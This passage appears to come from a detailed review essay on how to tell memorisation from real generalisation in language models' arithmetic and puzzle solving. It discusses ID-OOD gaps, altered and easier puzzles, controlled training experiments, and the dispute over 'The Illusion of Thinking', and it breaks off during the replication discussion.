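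If the log-odds gap clearly changes from level to level, the tester can rule out a constant difficulty penalty, but not difficulty in general. Suppose every column of digits carries the same small risk of a fatal mistake, and unfamiliar problems have twice as many columns. A model that solves a share a of the familiar problems then solves a² of the unfamiliar ones. The gap is a − a², which again forms a valley, with its peak at a = 50%. In log-odds, though, the gap is ln((1 + a)/a), which grows from 0.72 when a is 95% to 1.10 at 50% and 2.40 at 10%, even though the model has memorised nothing.

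Scylla's published scores allow a rough check of the constant penalty. GPT-4o's generalisation score is 0.457 on the four-sum tasks and 0.238 at the 2^N level. If each level were a single task with a penalty of 1.5, these scores would imply gaps of 22 and 30 points, and the gap would peak at 2^N. Qi and colleagues found the peak one level lower. A constant penalty can produce their result only if it is below about 0.43, which would limit the gap to about 11 points.

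This still isn't good evidence of memorisation, because each level's score averages several tasks. The 2^N level has four, and a score of 0.238 is close to what a model would get by solving one perfectly and failing the other three. Such a model would have almost no gap at that level, because its score on every task would be at or near the maximum or minimum. Scores for each task would show whether this happened.

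With those scores, a tester could plot OOD accuracy against ID accuracy for many tasks and models and fit a curve. Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) use this approach for a different purpose in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, where they predict a model's OOD accuracy from its ID accuracy and analyse how far the actual figure is above or below the prediction. If unfamiliar numbers make every task harder in much the same way, most tasks should fall close to the curve. A task well below it needs a further explanation, which could be memorised facts or a difficulty specific to that task.

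The difficulty controls described earlier can separate familiarity from difficulty. If a gap persists after matching length and the number of correct answers, and allowing for addition errors, familiarity is the best remaining explanation. Even then, the model could have memorised facts about the common numbers or just had more practice with them.

### Between recall and a full algorithm

Research into how models do arithmetic internally suggests that the distinction used so far, between recalling something and following a general procedure, is too simple.

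Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied four open models, mainly Llama3-8B. They replaced the activity of individual components with activity recorded during a different problem, and checked which replacements changed the answer. About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5% of each layer, were enough to account for most of the model's arithmetic in its middle and later layers. They classed 91% of these neurons as following simple rules that respond to a pattern in the numbers. For 226 − 68, for example, one neuron responds because the answer is between 150 and 180, and makes every answer in that range slightly more likely. The correct answer becomes the most likely because many such rules add to its probability. When they switched off all the neurons for one type of rule, accuracy on the problems it applied to fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage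 points.

Nikankin and colleagues describe this as a "bag of heuristics", neither memorisation nor a robust algorithm. That seems fair, because the rule for answers between 150 and 180 covers about 26,000 subtractions of whole numbers up to 1,000, which makes it far more general than a memorised sum, but it doesn't help with an answer of 190. A model that relied on such rules could do well on new problems in the ranges they cover and badly elsewhere, and its ID-OOD gap would measure how widely its rules apply. They tested only numbers up to 1,000, which these models read as single tokens, so the same rules may not handle Scylla's four-digit numbers.

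Some partial rules work on a much wider range of problems. A review of *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Anthropic's 2025 study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, describes a component that responds to numbers ending in 6 and 9 and promotes answers ending in 5. This is a memorised fact, but it gives the correct last digit for both 36 + 59 and 4136 + 2859. Combined with a rule that puts the first sum between 90 and 99, it leaves only 95. Covering every sum up to 199 would take 20 such ranges of ten numbers each, and covering every sum up to 19,999 would take 2,000. The model's answers would therefore get worse as the sums grew, even though the last-digit rule still worked perfectly.

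Other researchers have found something closer to a single method. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) presents evidence that three models represent numbers as points on a helix and add two numbers by combining their positions, much like adding hours on a clock face. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B uses the same 28 neurons for several kinds of addition. Asked which month is six months after August, the model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. This reuse of ordinary addition is good evidence against a memorised list of answers about months.

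Even this shared method may have a limited range. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026), a philosophical analysis of these findings, describes the mechanism as several circles with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. A number's position on a circle depends only on its remainder after division by the period, so 14 and 114 share a position on all six. The circles alone can therefore determine the last two digits of a sum but not its size, so the model needs another mechanism for the size. The paper's broader point is that people talk about one mechanism when there are several interacting ones.

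A model can also use a general method and a shortcut at the same time. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku names the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found a two-step route from Dallas to Texas to Austin, alongside a direct association. When they replaced the internal features for Texas with those for California, the model answered Sacramento, so the two-step route affects the answer. Their tools gave satisfying results for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the cases they report are the successes. The study therefore shows that the two routes can coexist, but not how often they do.

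The balance between general and shallow mechanisms can change quickly during training. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave versions of the open model OLMo3-32B from different points in training a few sums with the answers 1, 2, 3, followed by one whose answer wasn't 4. The model got the final sum right 81% of the time after 2.17 trillion tokens of training, never after 2.19 trillion, and 81.7% of the time after 2.21 trillion, while its scores on ordinary benchmarks stayed stable. Wen and colleagues think that the two kinds of mechanism compete for limited capacity, and that recent training data may determine which dominates.

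A tester who can't inspect a model's internals can still look for signs of partial rules by testing many number ranges instead of two. If the model has a general procedure with a small risk of error in each column, accuracy should fall fairly steadily as numbers get longer, perhaps with steps where the tokens split. If it relies on rules that work only in certain ranges, accuracy should vary between ranges whose numbers are equally long, and the weak ranges should stay weak on newly generated problems.

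### What a gap of zero means

A gap of zero is also ambiguous. If the model does moderately well on both sets, a difference could have shown up, so its absence is good evidence that success on that task doesn't depend on which of the two number ranges the tester uses. However, the model could still have memorised a solution template that works for both ranges.

A zero gap means almost nothing when a model gets nearly every problem wrong. When Razeghi and colleagues asked GPT-J-6B to convert hours to minutes without worked examples, it got only 1% right, and by one of their measures the gap in accuracy between frequent and rare numbers was zero. With two examples, accuracy rose to 19% and the gap to 58 points.

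When a general procedure already solves nearly every problem, extensive memorisation may still produce a small gap. Suppose the procedure solves 95% of both the familiar and the fresh problems, and memorised facts alone could solve 80% of the familiar ones. If the two succeed independently, the facts solve 80% of the familiar problems that the procedure misses. Accuracy on the familiar problems then rises to 99%, only 4 points above accuracy on the fresh ones.

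McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, encountered this ceiling with o1-preview, an early OpenAI model trained to reason at length before answering. It did about equally well on common and rare versions of five tasks, where earlier models had shown large differences. Differences appeared when the researchers made two of the tasks harder. The model was clearly better at sorting words into alphabetical order than into reverse order when every word began with the letter i, and better at decoding a shift cipher with a shift of 13 than with a shift of 12 when the decoded text was improbable. A small fixed penalty would produce this pattern, because it would be invisible near 100% accuracy and appear once the problems got harder.

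The number of reasoning tokens can reveal a difference between tasks even when accuracy is near 100%. In one test, a model scored 100% when it formed acronyms from the first letters of words and 99.9% when it used the second letters, but it generated far more reasoning tokens for the second version. Testers should therefore record the number of reasoning tokens as well as accuracy, and allow for the extra tokens needed to write longer numbers.

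Qi and colleagues cite o1-mini's almost flat gap as a sign that the model depends very little on memorisation. But the curve may be flat largely because the model's scores were close to the maximum. At its generalisation scores on the two hardest levels, the constant penalty of 1.5 from the earlier calculation would produce gaps of only 0.02 and 0.14.

A zero gap can also arise because both sets are familiar to the model. Razeghi and colleagues point out that even the rarer numbers in their tests occurred millions of times in the training data. Some of Scylla's OOD numbers, such as years, are also common in ordinary text. If a model was trained on many examples from both ranges, comparing them reveals little about how it would handle numbers that rarely appeared in its training data. Razeghi and colleagues say that a zero gap may be necessary to demonstrate reasoning but is probably not enough.

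Success on one kind of unfamiliar input also doesn't guarantee success on another. Boglioni and colleagues trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, then tested them on seven unfamiliar datasets for the same task. OPT 30B, an open model, scored 86.0% on one dataset and 49.7% on another, where guessing would score 50%. Models that do better on familiar data tend to do better everywhere, so the researchers removed that effect before comparing results on the unfamiliar datasets. They found no consistent pattern in what remained, as scores on two datasets could rise and fall together for one model but move in opposite directions for another.

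That study covers only language inference and follows models through a short period of extra training, so its findings may not carry over to arithmetic. Wen and colleagues found something similar on a wider range of tasks, including arithmetic. Whether a version of a model generalised on one dataset was usually a poor predictor of whether it generalised on another in the same test, although the correlation was higher for larger models. A tester who finds no gap between two-digit and four-digit numbers should therefore claim only that the model handles larger numbers.

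## Checking the result with altered problems and known training data

A gap in performance between two-digit and four-digit lists is hard to interpret because the unfamiliar problems are also harder, and because outsiders rarely know what the model trained on. A tester can control for difficulty by altering familiar problems in ways that keep them equally hard or even make them easier. The tester can also train a model on problems of their own choosing, so that the training data is known.

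### Small changes of equal difficulty

*On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2024) uses puzzles about an island where knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. The solver must work out from the islanders' statements which of them are knights and which are knaves.

Suppose Ann says that Ben is a knave, and Ben says that both of them are knaves. Ben can't be a knight, because a knight can't truthfully call himself a knave. So Ben is a knave, his claim is false, and Ann must be a knight. Now suppose Ben instead says that at least one of them is a knave. If Ben were a knave, his claim would be true, but knaves always lie. So Ben is a knight and Ann is a knave. The two puzzles look almost identical and take about the same amount of reasoning, but a model that recalled the first answer would get both Ann and Ben wrong in the second.

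Xie and colleagues' program generates puzzles with two to eight people and alters them by replacing all or part of one person's claim. It then solves each altered puzzle and keeps only those with a different answer from the original. It can also change the names, the order of the claims or the words for the two roles without changing the logic.

They combine two measurements into a score called LiMem (from "local inconsistency-based memorization"):

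LiMem = accuracy × (1 − consistency ratio).

Accuracy is the share of the original puzzles that the model solves. The consistency ratio is the share of those solved puzzles that it still solves after the change. If a model solves 90 of 100 training puzzles and still solves 36 of those after the change, the consistency ratio is 0.4 and LiMem is 0.9 × (1 − 0.4) = 0.54. The model solved 54 of the 100 puzzles only in their original form. A low LiMem is hard to interpret without the accuracy, because a model that solves nothing also scores 0.

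Xie and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama-3-8B and GPT-4o-mini, training them further on up to 1,000 puzzles for each number of people. LiMem reached about 0.5 on the eight-person training puzzles. Rewording a puzzle generally lowered accuracy less than changing its logic did, so the models had stored more than the exact text.

The exception was swapping the roles, so that knights lie and knaves tell the truth. The models then solved almost none of the puzzles, and LiMem for Llama-3-8B was about 0.8. These failures probably reflect the ordinary associations of the word "knight" more than memory of particular puzzles. The swap resembles the counterfactual tasks of Wu and colleagues, which also change a background rule.

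A more surprising result is that memorisation and generalisation rose together. As Llama-3-8B went through the training puzzles again and again, its LiMem increased, yet a smaller share of its correct answers failed after a change. Both can happen because accuracy is rising too, as in this invented example with 100 training puzzles:

| Stage of training | Solved | Still solved after the change | Share of solved puzzles that fail | LiMem |
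|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40 | 10 | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| Late | 95 | 45 | 0.53 | 0.50 |

The model has memorised more puzzles by the late stage, but it can also solve more than four times as many in a form it has never seen.

Tests other than the altered puzzles also gave evidence of real generalisation. Models trained on puzzles with one number of people usually got better at puzzles with other numbers of people. After training on 10,000 eight-person puzzles with answers but no working, GPT-4o-mini solved 52% of new eight-person puzzles, up from almost none. There are about 10²⁴ such puzzles, so it can't have recalled the answers. Llama-3-8B improved even when every answer in its training set had at least one person's role wrong. GPT-4o-mini did not, but it did improve when no more than half the answers were wrong.

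A high LiMem is therefore good evidence that a model has memorised some puzzles, but poor evidence that it can't reason. It also overstates memorisation in unreliable models. Suppose a model has memorised nothing and solves any puzzle of a certain difficulty with probability p. It solves a share p of the originals and fails a share 1 − p of their altered versions, so its LiMem is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p = 0.5. Unreliability alone can hardly produce the 0.5 that Xie and colleagues found, but it could produce many lower scores.

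The tester can correct for this by also counting the puzzles that the model fails in their original form but solves after the change. Subtracting this count from the number solved only in their original form, then dividing by the total number of puzzles, gives accuracy on the originals minus accuracy on the altered puzzles. This difference should be zero on average for a model that has not memorised the puzzles. The tester can also calculate LiMem for puzzles outside the training set. Xie and colleagues did this and generally found lower scores than for the training puzzles.

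The bias matters for *Logic-RL* (Xie, Gao and colleagues, 2025), a later study by a different group that used LiMem to compare two ways of training a 7-billion-parameter model on puzzles with three to seven people. In the first, the model generated many answers and was trained to imitate the correct ones. LiMem rose quickly, while accuracy on new puzzles improved only slightly. In the second, reinforcement learning, the model received a reward for each correct answer. Accuracy on new puzzles rose much further, and LiMem barely rose or even fell.

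They conclude that models trained by imitation memorise, while those trained by reinforcement learning generalise. But reinforcement learning raised average accuracy from 19% to 89%, and over that range p(1 − p), where p is accuracy, rises from 0.15 to 0.25 and then falls to 0.10. LiMem may therefore fall just because the model makes fewer mistakes. The model's accuracy on eight-person puzzles is stronger evidence of generalisation, since it rose from 1% to 67% without any eight-person puzzles in training.

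### Changes that make a problem easier

Even a careful tester may misjudge whether an altered problem is equally hard. Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, avoided this issue by making the altered problems easier. They collected 97 well-known puzzles from the internet and edited each by hand, changing as little as possible, to make the answer obvious. They call the results "unpuzzles".

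One of the original problems has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. When two of different colours meet, both turn into the third colour. The task is to determine whether they can all become the same colour. They can't, but proving it takes some ingenuity. Each meeting lowers two of the counts by one and raises the other by two, so the remainders when the counts are divided by 3 all shift by the same amount. The remainders start different (1, 0 and 2), so they stay different. If the chameleons were all one colour, the other two counts would both be zero and have the same remainder.

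The unpuzzle has 15 purple chameleons instead of 13. Each purple one can now meet a yellow one, and they all turn maroon.

All ten models did worse on the unpuzzles than on the originals. OpenAI's o3 fell from 87.6% to 74.2%, o1 from 86.7% to 59.8%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro from 79.4% to 17.5%. The drops range from 13 to 62 points in Malek and colleagues' table, but from 9 to 54 in their text. If unfamiliar problems lowered accuracy only by being harder, accuracy should have risen on the unpuzzles, which are easier than the originals.

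The models' written solutions point to memorisation. In 22 of its 97 solutions, o1 gave a wrong answer by repeating the solution to the original puzzle almost exactly. Gemini 1.5 Pro did so in 40. Some correct answers also came from the original solution. On the chameleon puzzle, o1 went through the argument about remainders, found that it no longer ruled out all the chameleons becoming one colour, and answered yes. The argument can rule a colour out but can't show how to reach it, so o1 hadn't proved its answer.

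One could object that the unpuzzles are easier only for people, and there is evidence that difficulty for people and difficulty for models can differ. In *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) estimated the difficulty of each question in six benchmarks from the answers of thousands of models. The correlations between these estimates and human measures, such as school grade and number of reasoning steps, were mostly weak or close to zero. The number of steps had a correlation of 0.49 with difficulty for models on one set of mathematics problems and −0.08 on another.

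Malek and colleagues have a good answer to this objection. They rewrote 64 of the unpuzzles in a new setting with the same logic, which they call "context-shifted" versions. In one, the chameleons became 31 Spurs fans, 31 Arsenal fans and 49 Chelsea fans, who switch to the third team whenever fans of two different teams meet. If models did badly on the unpuzzles because the logic was too hard for them, they should do just as badly on the context-shifted versions.

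| Model | Original puzzle | Unpuzzle | Same easy logic, new setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | 33% | 52% |
| o1 | 77% | 50% | 59% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72% | 55% | 66% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 80% | 67% | 73% |
| o3 | 73% | 75% | 80% |

All nine models in this comparison did better in the new setting than on the unpuzzles. The difference for a single model can be small, as with o3, whose 5 points amount to three problems. But nine differences in the same direction are hard to explain by chance, even though the results are not fully independent because the models answered the same questions.

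It is less clear how much of each drop comes from the famous wording. The new setting restored 19 of the 25 points that GPT-4o lost, but only 9 of o1's 27. Memorised solutions may have raised o1's score on the originals above what it could work out for itself, or the new versions may still have resembled the originals enough to mislead it. The rewriting may also have made the questions clearer, since o1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash drafted the new versions.

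A model might also treat an unpuzzle as a misprint and answer the famous version instead. This would still count as memorisation, but the error would come from a poor choice of which question to answer rather than from an inability to reason.

Generated number lists aren't famous enough to trivialise in quite this way, but a tester can trivialise the well-known templates behind them. For example, a tester could give the list 12, 47, 85, 31, 68, 54, 90, 23 and ask for three numbers whose sum is greater than 122. This looks like three-sum, but the three largest numbers are a correct answer, and 44 of the 56 possible triples work. A model that ran the standard three-sum routine would wrongly answer 31, 68 and 23, which add up to exactly 122. No other triple has that sum, so a model that kept giving such answers would almost certainly be using the memorised template. The matching context-shifted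 problem could ask for three crates that together weigh more than 122 kilograms.

### Choosing the training data

With altered problems, the tester still has to guess what the model has seen, but a tester who trains the model can choose what it sees. For example, a tester could split the 9,000 whole numbers from 1,000 to 9,999 into two random halves, train a model on three-sum lists from one half, and test it on new lists from each. Numbers in both halves are equally long and, on average, equally likely to be round or to produce accidental answers. If the model does clearly better on the half it trained on, the training must be the cause.

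None of the studies below includes this experiment, and most vary the difficulty of the problems instead of the numbers. But they share two of its advantages, because the researchers know the range of problems used in training and can measure a model's accuracy before and after training.

*OMEGA* uses 40 generators of mathematics problems to test three kinds of generalisation. Exploratory problems are more complex versions of the training problems. For example, the model trains on counting rectangles inside an octagon and must then count them inside a dodecagon. Compositional problems combine two skills the model practised separately.

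Transformative problems look like the training problems but can't be solved with the method the model practised. In one case, the model trains on cubic equations that can be solved by testing a list of possible rational roots. It must then solve x⁵ + 10x³ + 20x − 4 = 0, which has no rational roots. Substituting x = t − 2/t makes this equation solvable by turning it into a quadratic in t⁵.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model, with reinforcement learning on 1,000 problems for each experiment. In the exploratory tests, they trained it on the two lowest complexity levels. On logic-grid puzzles, accuracy at those levels rose from 30% to 91%, and the trained model solved 83% of more complex puzzles. Geometry accuracy rose by 31 points at the trained levels and 8 points above them. On greatest-common-divisor problems, accuracy at the highest level stayed at 3%, even after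 training on all four lower levels.

The model's accuracy on rotating polygons rose from 13% to 69%, but its accuracy on compositional problems, which combined two practised skills, typically rose by less than 6 points. In a separate analysis in the same study, gains for some pairs of related skills were 7.5 to 15 points. On most transformative problems, accuracy stayed low, often at zero.

The transformative problems are also harder, so low scores alone don't show that the model can't move beyond the method it practised. The results for finding the rank of a matrix are better evidence, because the untrained model already solved 70% of the transformative problems. Training raised accuracy on the practised kind by 56 points and lowered it on the transformative kind by 30. The test problems were the same before and after training, so their difficulty can't explain the fall.

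This result also shows a weakness of the ID-OOD gap, which can widen whether a model gets better or worse at unfamiliar problems. *OMEGA* states that reinforcement learning narrows the gap, but its geometry figures imply that the gap widened by 23 points, even though the model improved on both familiar and unfamiliar problems. For matrix rank, the gap widened by 86 points, and the model got worse at unfamiliar problems.

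### Is there a break where the training stops?

If a model has learned something that works only for problems like those in its training set, its accuracy should drop sharply just outside the range it trained on. *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard* makes it possible to look for such a drop. In one experiment, the researchers used arithmetic word problems in which each step needs the result of the one before. They trained small models by reinforcement learning on problems with one to five steps and tested them on problems with up to 18. Here are the results for Llama-3.2-1B:

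| Steps | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 98% |
| 3 | 62% | 98% |
| 5 | 39% | 90% |
| 6 | 16% | 87% |
| 8 | 18% | 71% |
| 10 | 5% | 60% |
| 11 or more | 3% | 27% |

After training on problems of up to five steps, the model's accuracy falls by only 3 points between five steps and six, then declines gradually as problems get longer. The model was also much worse at long problems than short ones before this training, so the training can't have created that gap. The larger Llama-3.2-3B scored 98% at both five and six steps and 87% at eleven or more.

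The researchers conclude that models struggle to learn the underlying rules, because accuracy is always higher inside the training range. That seems too pessimistic for these results, since a model that had learned the rules but sometimes made mistakes would show the same gradual decline in accuracy.

Fine-tuning on written solutions looks more like memorisation. On two of the three problem types, it sometimes made models worse at the harder problems. When Kordi and colleagues fine-tuned models on one of ten difficulty bands at a time, the benefit was greatest in neighbouring bands and shrank with distance. In some distant bands, the models did worse than before fine-tuning.

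*Rethinking Easy-to-Hard* was mainly meant to test whether models generalise better if they are given easy problems before hard ones. The order made no consistent difference. Llama-3.2-1B scored 28% on problems of eleven or more steps with the easy-to-hard order and 27% with a random order.

### How far one example carries

Problems can differ from those in the training set in ways other than difficulty. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The Generalization Spectrum*, measured transfer at five distances from 64 programming-contest training problems. The nearest test is the training problem itself, solved in Python. The second is the same problem solved in another programming language, C++. The third keeps the task but sets it in a completely new story. The fourth is a different problem that needs the same category of algorithm, and the fifth is an unrelated contest problem.

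They compared three ways for a 4-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-4B-Thinking, to learn from the 64 problems: fine-tuning on written solutions, reinforcement learning with a reward for passing the tests, and in-context learning. In the last of these, the model does no training and instead gets a solved example in its prompt. Longer training usually increases both memorisation and transfer, so a method can look better at transfer simply because it ran for longer. To prevent this, Zhang and colleagues compared the two trained versions at points where they solved the same share of the original problems. At about 60%, the scores were:

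| Method | Same problem | In C++ | New story | Same category | Unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| Solved example in the prompt | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.61 | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.19 | 0.22 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.35 |

Fine-tuning raised the score by 35 points on the original problems but by only 2 points when the story changed. This comes close to measuring memorisation directly, since the task and its tests stayed the same under the new story. Imitating Python solutions also made the model write more C++ that wouldn't compile, which explains part of the loss in C++. On average, 17.6% of its C++ programs failed to compile, compared with 5.5% after reinforcement learning.

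When the prompt included a solved example, giving the problem a new story barely reduced the model's performance. The model could evidently recognise the same task in a different setting when given the solution. An example of a merely related problem was worse than no example.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning turns memorisation into transfer more efficiently than fine-tuning does. On C++, reinforcement learning did better than fine-tuning at three of the four matched levels of memorisation and worse at the lowest. But its gains on the more distant problems may not come from memorised solutions. It added 13 points on unrelated problems (the last column), which must come from getting better at contest problems in general. It added only 10 points when the story changed and 9 in the same category, so at this level of memorisation there is no sign that the model carried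 a specific solution over to a new story. Each column covers 64 problems, with standard errors of up to about 0.06, so small differences between columns could be noise.

Hints during reinforcement learning helped the model learn the original problems faster but did not help it generalise further. With a hint naming the key idea, it reached the 60% mark after 60 training steps instead of 170, but it did worse on related and unrelated problems than without the hint.

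### Training a model from scratch

Llama and Qwen models were trained on vast amounts of text before these experiments, so it is uncertain what they had already seen. In *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) removed that uncertainty by training small models from scratch, with about 10.65 million parameters each. The models had to evaluate nested expressions, such as the double of a sum of squares, keeping only the last digit of each result.

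The researchers compared two designs. An ordinary model writes all its working in one long text and can read everything it has written so far. A recursive model works on each subproblem in a separate text and passes only the answer back.

The argument for the recursive design starts from the idea that learning favours the simplest rule that fits the training data. Suppose the task is to recognise strings of zeros followed by the same number of ones, and the training set contains every string of up to four symbols. Only 01 and 0011 qualify. A rule that lists those two strings fits the data and may be simpler than counting, but it rejects 000111. In the same way, an ordinary model may find a pattern somewhere in its working that happens to predict the answer, but a recursive model can't use such a pattern if it is in text the model doesn't see.

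In one experiment, both models trained on expressions whose working took up to 595 tokens. Within that limit, both were almost perfect.

| Length of working, relative to the limit | Recursive model | Ordinary model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1.25 times | 99.3% | 79.0% |
| 1.25 to 1.5 times | 99.3% | 24.5% |
| 1.5 to 2 times | 99.6% | 14.2% |
| 3 to 5 times | 92.4% | 10.1% |
| More than 5 times | 76.4% | 9.7% |

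At twice the limit, the ordinary model is little more accurate than a random guess among ten digits. This sharp drop, which didn't appear with the word problems, may have a mundane cause. Both designs learn separate parameters for each position in a text, but the ordinary model had no training on positions much beyond 595, while the recursive model's texts stay short. When Yang and colleagues split the problems by how many subproblems were open at once, the ordinary model declined more gradually and the recursive model stayed accurate.

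Their other experiments largely avoid the problem of position. They planted a shortcut in the training data, such as an intermediate value that always equalled the final answer, and tested the models on problems where the two differed. The ordinary model's accuracy fell from 100% when the shortcut worked to 7.0% when it failed. It gave the planted value as its answer to 92.7% of the new problems. Across six kinds of shortcut, its accuracy fell to between 0.3% and 14.7%, while the recursive model scored at least 86%.

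The researchers knew which wrong rule fitted the training data, so they could check whether the model's wrong answers followed it. No test of a finished commercial model can identify a learned rule this precisely. But the researchers planted the shortcuts themselves and chose ones that the recursive model couldn't detect. The experiment therefore shows that a model can reach perfect accuracy through a shortcut, but not how often ordinary training data contains one.

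### From small models to large ones

In all these training experiments, the tester gains control by using smaller models and narrower tasks. The models in *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard* have between 0.6 and 9 billion parameters. Kordi and colleagues got broadly consistent results from 1.5 billion parameters up to 14 billion, the size of the largest model they trained. Zhang and colleagues repeated their main findings on an 8-billion-parameter model from another family. This is useful evidence, but the leading commercial systems differ from these models in how they train and how long they reason before answering, as well as in size.

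Fine-tuning may also be a poor approximation of pretraining. In the knights-and-knaves experiments, Llama-3-8B was trained on each puzzle 50 times. A model has far less opportunity to memorise a puzzle that appears once or twice among trillions of tokens, although a famous puzzle may appear on thousands of pages.

Anyone can give altered problems to a commercial model, as Malek and colleagues did, but the tester has to infer what the model memorised. The newest models they tested date from the first half of 2025, and o3 had the smallest drop of the ten, so current systems may well do better on the unpuzzles.

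For some commercial models, a tester can combine the two approaches. Xie, Huang and colleagues used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to train GPT-4o-mini on their own puzzles without access to its parameters, though the cost limited them to five passes through the data. A tester could use such a service to run the experiment with two random halves of the four-digit numbers. Many of those numbers may already have appeared in the model's training data, but the random split makes that equally likely for both halves.

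## Why accuracy falls on the hardest problems

In most experiments so far, accuracy falls as problems get harder. The model's method may work only on easy problems, but a sound method can also fail on a long problem. The model may make one mistake in a thousand steps, reach the limit on the length of its answer, or be given a problem that has no solution. It may also be working step by step, without running code, on a problem it would normally solve with a short program.

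### Small errors over many moves

The Tower of Hanoi clearly shows the effect of small errors, because moving N disks takes 2^N − 1 moves, or 1,023 for ten disks. If a model gets each move right with probability p, and its errors are independent, it solves the ten-disk puzzle with probability p^1023. That probability is about 36% when p is 99.9%, and about 90% when p is 99.99%.

| Disks | Moves | 99% per move | 99.9% per move | 99.99% per move |
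|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% | 99% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% | 97% |
| 9 | 511 | 0.6% | 60% | 95% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% | 90% |
| 12 | 4,095 | about 0% | 2% | 66% |

The 99% column looks like a collapse, although the model uses the same method with the same care at every size.

In the Tower of Hanoi, each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves. If the chance of an error on each move stays the same, this roughly squares the success rate, so a model that solves 90% of puzzles at one size should solve about 81% at the next, then 66%, 43% and 18%. If accuracy falls much more steeply, either the model makes more errors per move on larger puzzles or something other than errors is causing it to fail.

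*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) makes the same argument in reverse, that a small gain in accuracy per step can greatly lengthen the tasks a model can finish. A model has about an even chance of completing 69 steps at 99% accuracy per step, and 693 steps at 99.9%. To separate execution from planning, the researchers gave models the plan and the knowledge they needed. Accuracy per step still fell as the task went on, partly because models made more mistakes once their earlier mistakes were in the context. Larger models had the same problem, but letting models think before answering reduced it. Errors are therefore not independent, and p^n is only a first approximation of the chance of completing n steps at accuracy p.

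The approximation can still fit well. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) tested models on the first c moves of a ten-disk puzzle, with the disk labels shuffled so that a memorised solution wouldn't help. Accuracy collapsed as c grew, and the curve matched a mathematical model in which small random errors build up. The fit doesn't rule out every other explanation, but it shows that accuracy can collapse without a sudden loss of method. A model that follows the right procedure but occasionally makes a mistake has generalised in the sense used here, even though it is unreliable.

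### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

In June 2025, researchers at Apple drew the opposite conclusion from a similar collapse. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, tested reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, on four puzzles of adjustable size:

- Tower of Hanoi, with N disks.
- Checker Jumping, in which N red and N blue checkers in a row swap sides by sliding or jumping forwards into the one empty space. This takes (N + 1)² − 1 moves.
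- River Crossing, in which N actors and their N agents cross a river in a boat with k seats. No actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too.
- Blocks World, in which the solver rearranges stacks of blocks by moving only the top ones.

The models included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. Most experiments allowed 64,000 tokens per answer and 25 attempts at each size. A single illegal move made an attempt fail.

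On every puzzle, accuracy declined and then dropped to almost zero. On the Tower of Hanoi, it collapsed at around eight disks. Near the collapse, the models also began to use fewer thinking tokens, although they had plenty left. Putting a solution algorithm in the prompt made no real difference. On River Crossing, Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed with only three pairs, making an error by about the fourth of the 11 moves required. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that these models "fail to develop generalizable problem-solving capabilities" for planning.

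Lawsen (2025) published a set of objections, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, on 10 June and credited the model Claude Opus with most of the writing. Malek and colleagues note that the comment began as a joke but consider some of its objections legitimate.

One objection is that some answers are too long for the token limit. At about ten tokens per move, a limit of 64,000 tokens fits a solution for twelve disks (40,950 tokens) but not thirteen (81,910), so no model could have passed the original tests above twelve disks by listing every move. But accuracy collapsed at far fewer disks, and an eight-disk solution needs only about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen acknowledges this and suggests that models choose to stop early, citing an output in which a model wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". This shows that some attempts ended that way, but not how many.

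The objection to River Crossing is correct. A three-seat boat can't get more than five pairs across under these rules, yet Shojaee and colleagues still used one for six or more pairs and counted every attempt as a failure. A model that correctly answered that the puzzle was impossible would have scored zero.

Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, which takes 32,767 moves. They did very well, using under 5,000 tokens, although Lawsen ran too few trials for firm figures. The recursive program for the Tower of Hanoi appears in many textbooks and is the same for 15 disks as for 3. The result therefore shows that the models knew the method, which few people doubted, but not whether they could carry it out.

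### The replication and the reply

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, reran two of the puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro, ten times for each configuration. To keep each answer short, they asked for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time, starting each request from the position the last one had reached. The model still failed consistently with about eight disks or more. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse, struggling with four or more. They mostly made legal moves but kept returning to earlier positions.

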